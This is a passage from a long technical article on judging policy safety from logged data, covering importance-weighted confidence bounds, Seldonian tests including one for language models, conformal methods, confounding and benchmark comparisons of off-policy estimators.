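| 100 episodes with a violation | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 safe episodes | 495 | 9,405 |

The classifier flags 590 episodes, or 5.9%, and only 95 of those (16%) contain a real violation. An estimator that counts every flag as a violation will give a violation rate almost six times too high. It will also hide most of the difference between policies, because doubling the true violation rate would raise the estimate only from 5.9% to 6.8%. The sepsis flags did much better because nearly 10% of the patients died and only 0.3% of the survivors had a flag four hours before the end.

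Classifying individual steps makes false alarms more common. If the classifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe step, it will flag at least one step in 92% of harmless 50-step episodes.

An evaluator who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate from the 5.9% of episodes flagged and dividing by 0.95 − 0.05 gives the true violation rate of 1%. But the error rates have to hold for the target policy's episodes, which may look different from those in the log. If the target policy drives more smoothly and triggers false alarms in only 4% of safe episodes, the classifier flags 4.9% of its episodes, and the same correction gives about −0.1%. The evaluator would conclude that a policy with a 1% violation rate is safe. Measuring the new false-alarm rate would require episodes from the target policy, which nobody has run.

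## From an estimate to a decision: confidence bounds and rare harm

Even if every violation in the log is labeled correctly, an estimate below the limit is not enough to accept a policy, because the estimate varies from one log to the next. Suppose the limit is a violation rate of 2% and the policy's true rate is 2.2%. In 500 episodes of this policy, there is about a 46% chance of ten or fewer violations. The estimate would then be 2% or less, and an evaluator who compared only the estimate with the limit would accept an unsafe policy.

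The usual remedy is to accept a policy only if an upper confidence bound on its cost or violation rate is within the limit. A 95% bound is too low on at most 5% of the logs the behaviour policy might have produced, so an unsafe policy passes on at most 5% of them. As before, α stands for this share of logs.

### Five hundred clean episodes

In the easiest case, the evaluator has 500 independent episodes of the target policy, and none contains a violation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound. After n episodes without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that a delivery robot hits someone in at most one episode in 1,000, the evaluator would need 2,995 episodes without a collision. One violation among the original 500 episodes would raise the bound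 from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

Episodes from another policy support much less. Suppose no importance weight can be larger than M. Then

P_π(violation) = E_π_b[w(τ) × (1 if τ contains a violation, otherwise 0)] ≤ M × P_π_b(violation)

After 500 clean logged episodes, the behaviour policy's violation rate is at most 0.6%, so the target policy's rate is at most M × 0.6%, where M is the largest weight. In the missing-hazard example, the fatal action has a weight of 50, which makes the bound 30%. The evaluator would need 25,000 clean episodes to lower it to 0.6%. If M is about 167 or more, 500 clean episodes don't rule out even a 100% violation rate. If the target policy can take an action that the behaviour policy never takes, there is no largest weight, and no number of clean episodes is enough.

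### Bounding an importance-weighted estimate

A more general bound allows for logs that contain violations and for costs of different sizes. It starts from the weighted cost of each episode, Yᵢ = w(τᵢ) C(τᵢ). The expected value of Yᵢ is the target policy's expected cost, and every Yᵢ lies between 0 and a maximum R. Any bound on the mean of independent values with a known range therefore applies to the target policy's expected cost. In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh used bounds on importance-weighted returns to decide whether a new policy should replace an old one.

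Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest version. The probability that the average Ȳ falls ε or more below its expected value is at most exp(−2nε²/R²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives the upper bound

U = Ȳ + R × √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

This uses only the range, so one enormous possible weight widens the bound even if it almost never occurs. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use for their strictest guarantees, puts the standard deviation s of the weighted costs in the main term instead. In its usual two-sided form, the upper bound is

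U = Ȳ + s × √(2L/n) + 3RL/n, where L = ln(3/α)

The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks faster as the log grows. These are the 95% bounds for the three-step log, where the estimated violation rate is 14.3%, n is 125, s is 0.149 and R is 0.353, the weight of a failure at step 3:

| Method | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 18.1% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 21.5% |
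| Student's t-test | 16.5% |

With a limit of 20%, the target policy is safe, but an evaluator using the empirical Bernstein bound would reject it. That bound does better when R is large and most weighted costs are close to 0, which is not the case here. The evaluator must choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the lowest of several bounds makes a false pass more likely.

In the fifty-step task, a failure at the last step has a weight of 1,135. With 10,000 logged episodes, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone is 139 percentage points. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 1.4 million episodes.

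### What the t-test and the bootstrap assume

The t-test's bound in the table is lower because its formula, U = Ȳ + t × s/√n, leaves out R. For this log, t is about 1.66. The test assumes that the average Ȳ is normally distributed across logs, which is a reasonable approximation for a large log with moderate weights.

The bootstrap samples trajectories from the real log, with replacement, to create thousands of new logs of the same size, and calculates the estimate for each. The 95th percentile of these estimates is the upper bound. This method does not require a normal distribution, but it assumes that the log is representative of the trajectories the behaviour policy could have produced.

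Both methods fail when the log is missing the most important episodes. In the missing-hazard example, if a 50-episode log doesn't include the fatal action, every weighted cost is 0. The standard deviation s is therefore also 0, and both methods give an upper bound of 0% for a policy that kills in half of its episodes. The empirical Bernstein bound is 1,228%, which is too loose to be useful but prevents the policy from being passed as safe.

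The evaluator can get a better bound from the same log by putting a lower bound on the share of safe episodes. Each safe action has a weight of 0.505, so the estimated safe share is 50.5%, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a lower bound of 38% on the true share. The violation rate is therefore at most 62%, which is close to the true 50%. This works because any weight missing from the average counts as harm. Clipping large weights is also acceptable because it can only lower the estimated safe share. The approach does worse on the three-step log, where successes have much larger weights than failures, and bounding the success rate gives an upper limit of 52% on violations instead of 21.5%.

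Cho and colleagues found that bounds based on a normal approximation can fail in practice. They tested such bounds, with α set to 10%, on records from a text-message experiment. With 500 or fewer records and only a quarter of them left for the final test, up to 44% of the accepted policies broke a constraint. The gap is large, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 10% level applies to all runs, including those where the method accepts nothing.

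### The Seldonian test

A confidence bound holds for a policy that the evaluator chose without looking at the test data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turn this into a requirement for the whole training algorithm:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α

D is the log, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns when it trains on D, and g measures how far that policy's harm exceeds the limit. They call algorithms that meet this requirement Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A common way to build one has four steps:

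1. Split the log at random into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

An unsafe candidate can pass only if the bound is lower than the candidate's true harm. Because the candidate doesn't depend on the held-out data, this happens with probability at most α. A poor search in step 2 makes "no solution found" more likely but doesn't change this limit.

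The procedure counts "no solution found" as safe by definition, but in practice the operator then keeps the existing policy, which may itself be dangerous. Splitting the log also widens the bound, since using half the episodes makes its main term about 1.4 times as wide.

Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy chooses the insulin dose before each meal. They required high confidence that a new policy would not increase the prevalence of dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current one. Over 200 trials, a standard algorithm often returned policies that did increase it, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it could improve on the current policy with three to six months of data. By the reasoning above, no failures in 200 trials means a failure rate of at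 most about 1.5%, which is good evidence that the method works in this simulator. But the requirement only compares the new policy with the current one, so the new policy may cause low blood sugar just as often.

### A Seldonian test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the same procedure to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that score well on a second model trained to predict people's preferences. Their version, HC-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. The policy is the language model, an episode is one response to one prompt, and the constraint is that the average cost over prompts must not exceed a limit.

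During training, the algorithm requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit. This pessimistic constraint makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test. The candidate then answers a held-out set of prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives the upper bound.

This test needs no importance weights, because the candidate policy generates its own answers and nobody has to read them. That is a big advantage over medicine or driving, where the evaluator wants to avoid running the candidate.

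In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small model 30 times with α = 10%, and none of the resulting models was unsafe by their cost measure. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so the result barely supports the 10% guarantee. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe one.

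They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, at five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. They ran only one trial per limit, and the pessimistic training constraint, rather than the final test, may explain the difference.

A more basic problem is that a limit of 0 has no fixed meaning, because the cost model learns only from comparisons of which of two responses is more harmful. The costs that SafeMIL and OSIL learn have the same problem. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training objective that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out. The constraint also applies to the average score, and scores can be negative. If 99 responses score −1 and one very harmful response scores 50, the average is −0.49, and the model meets a limit of 0.

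### Choosing among many candidates

The Seldonian test loses its guarantee if the operator responds to "no solution found" by adjusting the training and testing again on the same held-out data. Suppose each new candidate is slightly over the limit and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the candidates pass or fail independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 passes.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of candidates. It is valid however the errors are related, but it makes each test stricter. Cho and colleagues worked with 2,949 candidate policies and an α of 10%, which leaves 0.0034% for each policy. This raises L in the empirical Bernstein formula from 3.4 to 11.4, so the evaluator needs more than three times as much data to keep the main term the same size.

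SNPL, their alternative, adds random noise to the selection so that it can't depend much on chance features of the data. It first calculates each policy's confidence bound on the full data set, adds noise to the bound, and compares the result with a noisy threshold. It keeps the first few policies that pass, up to ten in their experiments. It then calculates new bounds for those policies without noise and returns the one with the best estimated performance among those that still pass. If none does, it returns the existing policy.

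The noise ensures that changing any one record multiplies the probability of any selection by at most e^ε, a property borrowed from research on data privacy. When ε is small, the same policies would have been almost as likely to be selected from a fresh data set, so testing them on the same data makes the tests only slightly less reliable. Correcting for the remaining dependence lowers the error level from 10% to about 8.1% at the paper's setting. SNPL then divides that error level among ten policies instead of 2,949, which roughly halves the data needed for the same main term.

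One test of SNPL used 13,000 records from a randomised experiment at a technology company. The policies decided which users got text messages, and an acceptable policy had to improve user retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 records and the strictest type of guarantee, SNPL accepted a policy in 99.3% of simulations, compared with at most 34% for the other methods. None of the policies that SNPL accepted broke a constraint.

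This result is convincing for many candidates with small differences between them. In synthetic tests where the effects were easier to detect, SNPL did worse than the simple Bonferroni correction. With 500 candidates, SNPL accepted a policy in 19% of runs, compared with 63% for Bonferroni. The method also covers only single decisions with known probabilities. Each user in the experiment had a 50% chance of either treatment, so no weight exceeded 2. A log of long episodes would have much larger weights, and SNPL doesn't reduce them.

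### An average and a single episode

All these bounds apply to an average over episodes, which can hide rare disasters. Some evaluators therefore prefer to bound the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of episodes. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) describes methods that use importance weights to bound the whole distribution of outcomes, from which an evaluator can calculate this measure.

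Rare harm affects such a bound much more than the mean. Suppose the target policy has run for 500 episodes with a cost of at most 1 in each, but a collision would cost 400. The true collision rate could still be 0.6%. At that rate, the mean cost could be as high as 3.4, while collisions would make up 60% of the worst 1% of episodes and raise their average cost to about 240. With logged data and weights of up to 50, the collision rate could be 30%, and the worst 1% could consist entirely of collisions.

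A good average can also hide harm to particular people. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, so treating everyone improves the average. The paper's method limits the probability that a new person gets the treatment and is harmed by it. This is hard even in a randomised experiment, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment. The method is for a single yes-or-no decision with two possible outcomes, which is far simpler than a policy that acts over many steps.

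Conformal prediction bounds the cost of the next episode instead of the average cost. In the basic version, the evaluator sorts past episodes from the target policy by cost. With 99 past episodes, if the next one comes from the same distribution, the probability that its cost is no higher than the 95th smallest is at least 95%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But a 99.9% bound needs at least 999 past episodes, and a 95% bound gives no information about how bad the other 5% could be.

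When the episodes come from a different policy, the evaluator has to reweight them, which brings back the curse of horizon. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, avoid most of it by reweighting short segments. For each segment, they add up the rewards from k logged steps and then draw the rest of the return from a learned model:

estimated return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × (a return drawn from the model at the next state)

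One method samples segments in proportion to their importance weights and measures how far their estimated returns are from the predicted average. The typical size of this error determines the width of the interval for a new episode's return.

Each weight uses only k action ratios. In one test, the largest ratio at a single step is 1.5, so the product can reach 7.6 over five steps and about 190,000 over thirty. However, the method depends on the model. As the data set grows, coverage approaches at least the intended level minus two error terms, one for the weights and one for the model. The model term shrinks with the square root of γᵏ. With γ = 0.8 and k = 5, this factor reduces the model term by only 43%.

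In simulations with episodes of 30 steps, their 90% intervals contained the true return close to 90% of the time, while intervals taken directly from the learned model did so less often. But the policy changes were small. In one task, the probability of switching from one state to the other rose from 0.4 to 0.5, and the probability of switching back fell from 0.8 to 0.7. The theorem also assumes that returns vary continuously, so it doesn't cover a cost that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

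### Restraining the policy until the bound holds

An operator who can't show that a new policy is safe could run a more cautious version of it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy already known to meet the limit, π₀, and cap how much more often the new policy π may take any action:

π_β(a | s) is proportional to the smaller of π(a | s) and β × π₀(a | s)

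As β increases, the policy shifts from the old one to the new one. The method raises β step by step, each time checking the weighted average loss on the old policy's data. The check includes one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, and the method stops raising β before the total exceeds the limit.

The imaginary record matters most when a hazard is missing from the log. In the 50-episode log without a fatal action, all the recorded losses are 0, but the imaginary record still counts for β/(25.25 + β) of the total weight. If the limit on the fatality rate is 10%, the search therefore stops at a β of about 2.8. The restrained policy then takes the fatal action 5.3% of the time instead of 50%, which meets the limit.

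The formal guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. It allows the expected loss to exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much β would change if one record were different. With a limit of 10% and a loss of 0 or 1, an average relative change of 5% in β raises the guaranteed rate to 14.5%. In the small log above, replacing one safe record with a fatal one would halve β, so the guarantee would be of little use.

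Prinster and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as designing artificial sequences that stand in for biological molecules. More than 80% of the proposed sequences soon broke the design rules when the method wasn't used. The method let them control this rate, and a moderate limit also improved the best designs because fewer attempts were wasted. An invalid sequence only loses them time, so they could tolerate failure rates that would be unacceptable in a hospital. They also note that the guarantee is an average over situations and calibration data, and is less informative about whether a particular action is safe for a particular patient.

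### Certifying the data instead of the policy

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) applies a statistical test to the training data. People compare short clips and indicate which is safer, so the method does not need a cost label for each step. A model learns from these comparisons to score whole trajectories, and a policy is then trained to imitate only those with the highest scores.

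To decide how many trajectories to keep, the method draws 200 at random from the log and checks whether each one exceeded its cost limit. It starts with the top 15% of scores, which will include about 30 of the 200. In the main experiments, at most 25% of the selected trajectories may be unsafe, and the chance of certifying a selection that exceeds this limit must be at most 10%. If exactly 25% were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe trajectories among 30 would be just under 10%, so the method certifies the selection if it finds four or fewer. It then lowers the score threshold and repeats the test until a selection fails. If the first selection fails, the method issues no certificate.

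The guarantee covers the selected trajectories and not the policy trained on them, as Haroon and Fleming state clearly. Their experiments on 15 simulated tasks show that the two can differ in both directions:

- The method certified a selection on only four tasks, but the trained policies met the cost limit on 12. A trajectory with a cost of 26 counts as unsafe when the limit is 25, so a selection can fail the test and still produce a policy with an acceptable average.
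- For a simulated swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the 25% target. The policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9, almost three times the limit of 20.
- When they trained policies only on trajectories within the limit, the policies still exceeded it on three of 20 tasks.

Clean data helped, although imitation can still fail through distribution shift when the data are clean. A different learning method had exceeded the limit on both certified navigation tasks, but it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs on certified selections across the four tasks.

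The certificate's confidence level is also easy to misread. It limits how often the method both issues a certificate and is wrong, so if the method issues few certificates, all of them can be wrong. In repeated draws for one simulated robot, the method certified a selection less than 1% of the time, and every one of those certificates was wrong. The Seldonian test's guarantee works the same way. If all of an operator's candidates are unsafe and α is 5%, the test will reject at least 95% of them, but any that pass will be unsafe.

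To make a claim about the policy, Haroon and Fleming ran it in the simulator and applied an empirical Bernstein bound to the costs. The bound certified the average cost on 10 of the 15 tasks in every training run. This is the stronger guarantee, but getting it this way requires running the target policy.

### Assumptions that the log cannot verify

Each guarantee is conditional on facts about how the data arose and how the policy will be used:

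| Method | What the guarantee covers | What the log cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted bound | The target policy's expected cost or violation rate | No hidden confounders, support for every action, unchanged conditions |
| Chittepu and colleagues | The language model's average score on a learned cost | That the score reflects real harm, and that future prompts resemble the test prompts |
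| Cho and colleagues | Average outcomes of the selected policy compared with the existing one | That future users resemble those in the experiment |
| Jin and Egami | The chance that a new person gets the treatment and is worse off | No hidden confounders unless treatment was randomised, and an unchanged population |
| Gan and colleagues | The return of one new episode | No hidden confounders, support, accurate weights and return model, unchanged conditions |
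| Prinster and colleagues | The restrained policy's expected loss | That the old policy is safe, that the recorded action probabilities are right, and that future situations resemble past ones |
| Haroon and Fleming | The share of unsafe trajectories in the selection | That the 200 safety labels are right |

A hidden confounder is something that affected both the recorded action and the outcome but is missing from the record. Taufiq points out that it can make a treatment's effect impossible to determine even with infinite data. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, but the record doesn't show which. Frail patients die 20% of the time and the others 2%, whether or not they get a certain drug. Doctors give the drug to 10% of the frail patients and 90% of the others, so only 3.8% of the patients who get it die. A policy that gives the drug to everyone would have a death rate of 11%.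 With 100,000 records, the empirical Bernstein upper bound on that rate would be about 4.1%, and more data would bring it closer to the wrong value of 3.8%.

Random assignment removes this problem, as does using a program that acts only on recorded information as the behaviour policy. Both also provide the action probabilities, which the evaluator needs to check support. If the evaluator has to estimate those probabilities from the log, the largest possible weight is uncertain too.

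Conditions can change after the evaluator has computed a bound. Chittepu and colleagues mention users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which would make the held-out prompts unrepresentative. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and recalibrating when they occur, but monitoring can begin only once the policy is in use.

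## How the estimators compare in tests

Several groups have tested many estimators on the same logs, using simulators to find the target policies' true values. Most measured how accurately the estimators predicted or ranked returns, not how many unsafe policies would have been judged safe.

### Horizon, mismatch and model error

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 estimators on eight tasks. They tested four versions of importance sampling, eight "direct" methods, such as FQE, that learn values or state ratios from the log, and 21 hybrids of the two. The tasks ranged from small graphs with as few as two steps to Enduro, a driving video game with 1,000 steps and image input. They repeated each experiment ten times and found each target policy's true value by running it 10,000 times.

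Their measure of accuracy was the squared error divided by the square of the true value, which makes tasks with different reward scales comparable. They also counted how often each estimator's error was within 10% of the best one's. These are the results for the estimators they recommend:

| Estimator | Recommended for | Close to the best |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with FQE | A badly wrong model | 30.0% |
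| FQE | Random environments, very different policies | 23.7% |
| State ratios | Long episodes, similar policies | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | A badly wrong model, ample computing power | 17.3% |
| Q(λ) | Moderately different policies, ample computing power | 15.0% |
| Per-decision weighted importance sampling | Short episodes, similar policies | 4.7% |

Q(λ) is related to FQE, but each of its regression targets uses costs or rewards from many later steps. MAGIC, which Thomas and Brunskill introduced in 2016, uses a doubly robust estimate for the first part of an episode and a learned value for the rest. It combines the estimates from several possible switching points.

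No method was consistently the best. Even MAGIC with FQE was more than 10% worse than the best estimator in 70% of the conditions. Per-decision weighting was usually the best of the four versions of importance sampling, but it rarely came close to the best method overall. Three of the study's four authors had proposed FQE earlier the same year, so its good results needed confirmation from another group.

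Voloshin and colleagues also found that differences between the policies hurt accuracy more than long episodes, which were believed to be the main cause of bad estimates. They measured difficulty as the largest one-step ratio between the policies' action probabilities, raised to the power of the number of steps. A ratio of 2 over 16 steps is as difficult as a ratio of 16 over 4 steps, since both give 65,536. They started with short episodes and similar policies, then increased the difficulty by the same amount in two ways. Lengthening the episodes made the estimates about ten times less accurate, and making the policies more different made them about 100 times less accurate.

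This makes sense for methods that learn from single transitions. Suppose the target policy always takes a certain action. If the behaviour policy takes that action half the time, half of the logged decisions in each state show its effect, compared with only a sixteenth if the behaviour policy takes it one time in 16. An evaluator should therefore worry more about a large change of behaviour at one step than about a slight change at many steps.

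Doubly robust estimates did not always improve on the regression they were meant to correct. Direct methods often did better than hybrids when the environment was random, the log was small, or the evaluator had to estimate the behaviour policy. Hybrids were much better when Voloshin and colleagues hid part of the state, which made the regression model badly wrong. In Enduro, none of the direct methods clearly beat the average return in the log, an estimate that does not depend on the target policy.

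### Two smaller tests of model error and confounding

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) isolates the effect of a wrong regression model in a single-decision task where the benefit of acting depends on one feature of the situation. Rawat fitted one model that included this dependence and another that omitted it, using 20 simulated logs of 1,000 records each, and gave the estimators the true action probabilities.

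| Estimator | Correct model: bias | Correct model: typical error | Wrong model: bias | Wrong model: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.017 | 0.099 |
| Regression alone | −0.001 | 0.056 | −0.072 | 0.093 |
| Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The typical error is the root mean squared error, and the policy's true value is about 2.28. With the wrong model, regression alone still does slightly better than importance sampling at this sample size. But four times as many records would roughly halve the errors of the other two methods, while the regression error could not fall much below 0.072.

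This test favours the doubly robust estimator because its weights are correct and there is only one decision. Rawat notes that the experiment doesn't test what happens when the probabilities are wrong.

Another of Rawat's simulations tests confounding, a problem that Voloshin and colleagues say earlier research overlooked. A retailer decides whether to offer discounts to customers as they move towards a purchase, and market conditions affect both the retailer's decisions and the customers' progress. An estimator that did not account for market conditions overestimated how well discounts worked, and the error grew as the confounding became stronger.

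At full strength, the simulation's rules imply that customers who got a discount moved forward 68% of the time, but that the rate would be 61.5% if the retailer offered the discount to everyone. An estimator that included market conditions removed this bias.

### The DOPE benchmark

In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) created DOPE, a set of simulated control tasks with continuous actions and 10 to 96 target policies per task. They found each policy's true value by running it at least 1,000 times.

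DOPE has two parts, named after the data sets they use. In RL Unplugged, the logs cover the full training of several agents, including their failures, and the target policies were trained on these same logs. In D4RL, many of the logs come from narrower sources, such as a single trained policy or a few human demonstrations. The target policies there were mostly trained separately in the simulator, so they are more likely to visit states that the log doesn't cover.

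The table gives the median result over the tasks in each part. Regret@k is the gap between the best policy in the set and the best of the k policies that the estimator ranks highest. Fu and colleagues scale it to be 0 when those k policies include the best one and 1 when all k are as bad as the worst in the set.

| Estimator | RL Unplugged: rank correlation | RL Unplugged: regret@5 | D4RL: rank correlation | D4RL: regret@1 |
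|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, better version | 0.90 | 0.04 | not tested | not tested |
| FQE, distributional version | 0.69 | 0.11 | not tested | not tested |
| FQE, squared-error version | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| State-action ratios | −0.11 | 0.44 | −0.19 | 0.38 |

In a test by a different group, FQE again did well compared with importance sampling on the broad logs. On the D4RL logs, no method ranked the policies well. A correlation of about 0.2 is far too weak to rely on when choosing a policy that could hurt someone.

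The learned model did best on RL Unplugged. This method trains a network to predict the next state and reward, then runs the target policy in the resulting simulator. Voloshin and colleagues had found that such models could be among the worst direct methods, especially in complex tasks. The version that did best predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, each using the ones before it. Several members of the DOPE team had developed this version. The D4RL results don't include it, so we lack evidence that it would work on narrow logs.

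Importance sampling was at a disadvantage in DOPE for two reasons. Fu and colleagues didn't give the estimators the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so importance sampling had to estimate them from the log. The researchers also had to add a little noise to deterministic target policies to get usable weights. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* uses the true probabilities and reports that per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimation were more accurate in its experiments than in DOPE.

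The ranking of the methods on D4RL also depends on the measure. Of the five methods tested, importance sampling had the largest median error across the tasks, 604 compared with 398 for FQE, but the lowest median regret. FQE had the lowest mean regret.

### Failures that an average hides

Some individual results are much worse than the medians. In an RL Unplugged task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, the squared-error version of FQE had a rank correlation of −0.02 and a regret@5 of 0.99. This means that all five policies it ranked highest were almost as bad as the worst policy in the set.

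The distributional version of FQE had a correlation of 0.74 on the same task, and importance sampling, which did so badly on most other tasks, had a correlation of 0.91. The two versions of FQE differ in their loss function and other implementation details. An evaluator with only a log would have no true values for judging which one to trust. Voloshin and colleagues point out that tuning has the same problem, because someone training a game-playing program can check its score after each change, but off-policy evaluation has no such signal.

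Fu and colleagues also examined how the two strongest methods fail. The learned model failed by giving all the policies similar values, and the distributional version of FQE failed by greatly overestimating the value of poor policies. The second failure is more dangerous because it can lead an operator to choose a bad policy, while similar values give no particular reason to prefer a bad one.

No method estimated values accurately in AntMaze, a task in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Only importance sampling ranked policies consistently better than chance there.

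### Logs from one policy and logs from many

DOPE also shows how the source of the log affects the estimate. D4RL has five kinds of log for three of its simulated robots, the half-cheetah, the ant and the walker. The target policies are snapshots from training and range from random to expert. Averaging Fu and colleagues' regret@1 over the three robots gives these figures:

| Source of the log | Importance sampling | FQE |
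|---|---|---|
| A random policy | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| One half-trained policy | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| One expert policy | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| The half-trained and expert policies together | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Everything recorded in training up to the half-trained level | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The log from training helped importance sampling a great deal. A policy changes many times during training, so the log contains actions similar to those of many target policies, and more of these policies have some logged actions with substantial weights. A log from one expert contains hardly any of the actions typical of a poor policy, so importance sampling has little data on which to base its estimate.

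FQE changed much less. It can use transitions from any policy, but it depends on the log containing the states that the target policy would reach. A log from varied policies should also help here, because policies of different ability reach different states. That may partly explain why FQE ranked policies so much better on RL Unplugged than on D4RL, although the tasks and target policies also differed.

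Logs of random actions can't replace logs from varied policies. A walking robot that moves at random soon falls over, so its log contains many different actions but few states in which the robot is running. A log that includes some competent behaviour also covers later parts of the episode.

These averages cover only three robots, and individual results vary a lot between repetitions. Variety in the logs was also not enough to help importance sampling on RL Unplugged, where its median correlation was negative even though the logs come from several agents. Fu and colleagues suggest that the problem was the relationship between the behaviour and target policies. In their experience, every method works better when the behaviour policy is a noisy version of the target policy.

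### Extreme costs

FQE usually minimises squared errors, which makes it sensitive to the extreme value that a rare disaster can add to an otherwise ordinary log. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tests an alternative that learns the quantiles of the return (the values below which given shares of outcomes fall) and calculates the mean from them.

In a toy example, the rewards followed a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. Across 400 trials, all the quantile-based estimates of the mean were between −0.2 and 0.2. A notable share of the estimates from a squared-error method similar to FQE fell outside this range.

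That is an advantage for noisy rewards, but it may not carry over to rare harm. The rewards in this test were equally likely to be extremely high or extremely low, so reducing the influence of extreme values doesn't shift the average. Harm is one-sided, so reducing the influence of extreme values can make the estimate too low. For example, policy C in the first section has an expected cost of 5, all from one episode in 2,000. An evaluator that averaged 100 evenly spaced quantiles of its cost would estimate 0, because every one of those quantiles is 0.

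### Where OPC fits

Neither Voloshin and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues tested OPC. Its rank correlations on grasping robots were higher than most of those in DOPE, but the tasks, policies and logs differed, so the figures don't show that OPC is the better method.

DOPE would also be an awkward test for it, because most of DOPE's tasks have graded rewards instead of success or failure, and the benchmark's policies choose actions with a separate network. A fair comparison would need a task like grasping, FQE and importance sampling applied to the same policies, and a behaviour policy random enough for importance sampling to work.

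### How many unsafe policies pass

Newer work still usually measures accuracy and ranking. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tests an estimator that assembles artificial trajectories from pieces of the log, and compares it with older methods on error, rank correlation and regret. None of these measures counts how many unsafe policies an evaluator would accept.

In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) simulated a film recommender using real ratings and added 200 new films that the existing policy could never recommend. They then trained 210 policies with each of two methods. One used an ordinary model of what viewers would like, and the other used a conservative model that gave lower values to films with little data.

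The study estimated each policy's performance from 50,000 records and accepted the policy if the estimate exceeded the existing policy's performance. "Safe" here means only that a policy performs better than the existing one, so the study concerns bad recommendations, not physical harm.

The paper's names for the two kinds of error are confusing. Its null hypothesis is that the new policy performs the same as the existing one, so accepting an unsafe policy would normally be a Type I error. But the discussion shows that its table counts these as Type II errors, and one sentence about the doubly robust estimator then switches the names. In plain terms, the results are:

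| Estimator | Ordinary model: unsafe accepted | Ordinary model: safe rejected | Conservative model: unsafe accepted | Conservative model: safe rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 9.6% | 78.0% | 31.9% | 41.7% |
| Reward model alone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.7% |
| Doubly robust | 72.3% | 18.9% | 46.8% | 20.9% |

The reward model accepted every unsafe policy. Training had favoured policies with high predicted rewards, so the resulting policies tended to choose films whose rewards the model overestimated. The doubly robust estimator could correct these errors for films in the log, but it relied on the model for films that weren't in it.

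Importance sampling accepted the fewest unsafe policies, but mainly because it rejected most policies, safe or unsafe. If a test accepted policies at random, the share of unsafe policies it accepted and the share of safe policies it rejected would add up to 100%. For importance sampling, these two error rates add up to 88% in the first group and 74% in the second. For the doubly robust estimator, they add up to 91% and 68%. None of these tests was therefore much good at telling safe policies from unsafe ones.

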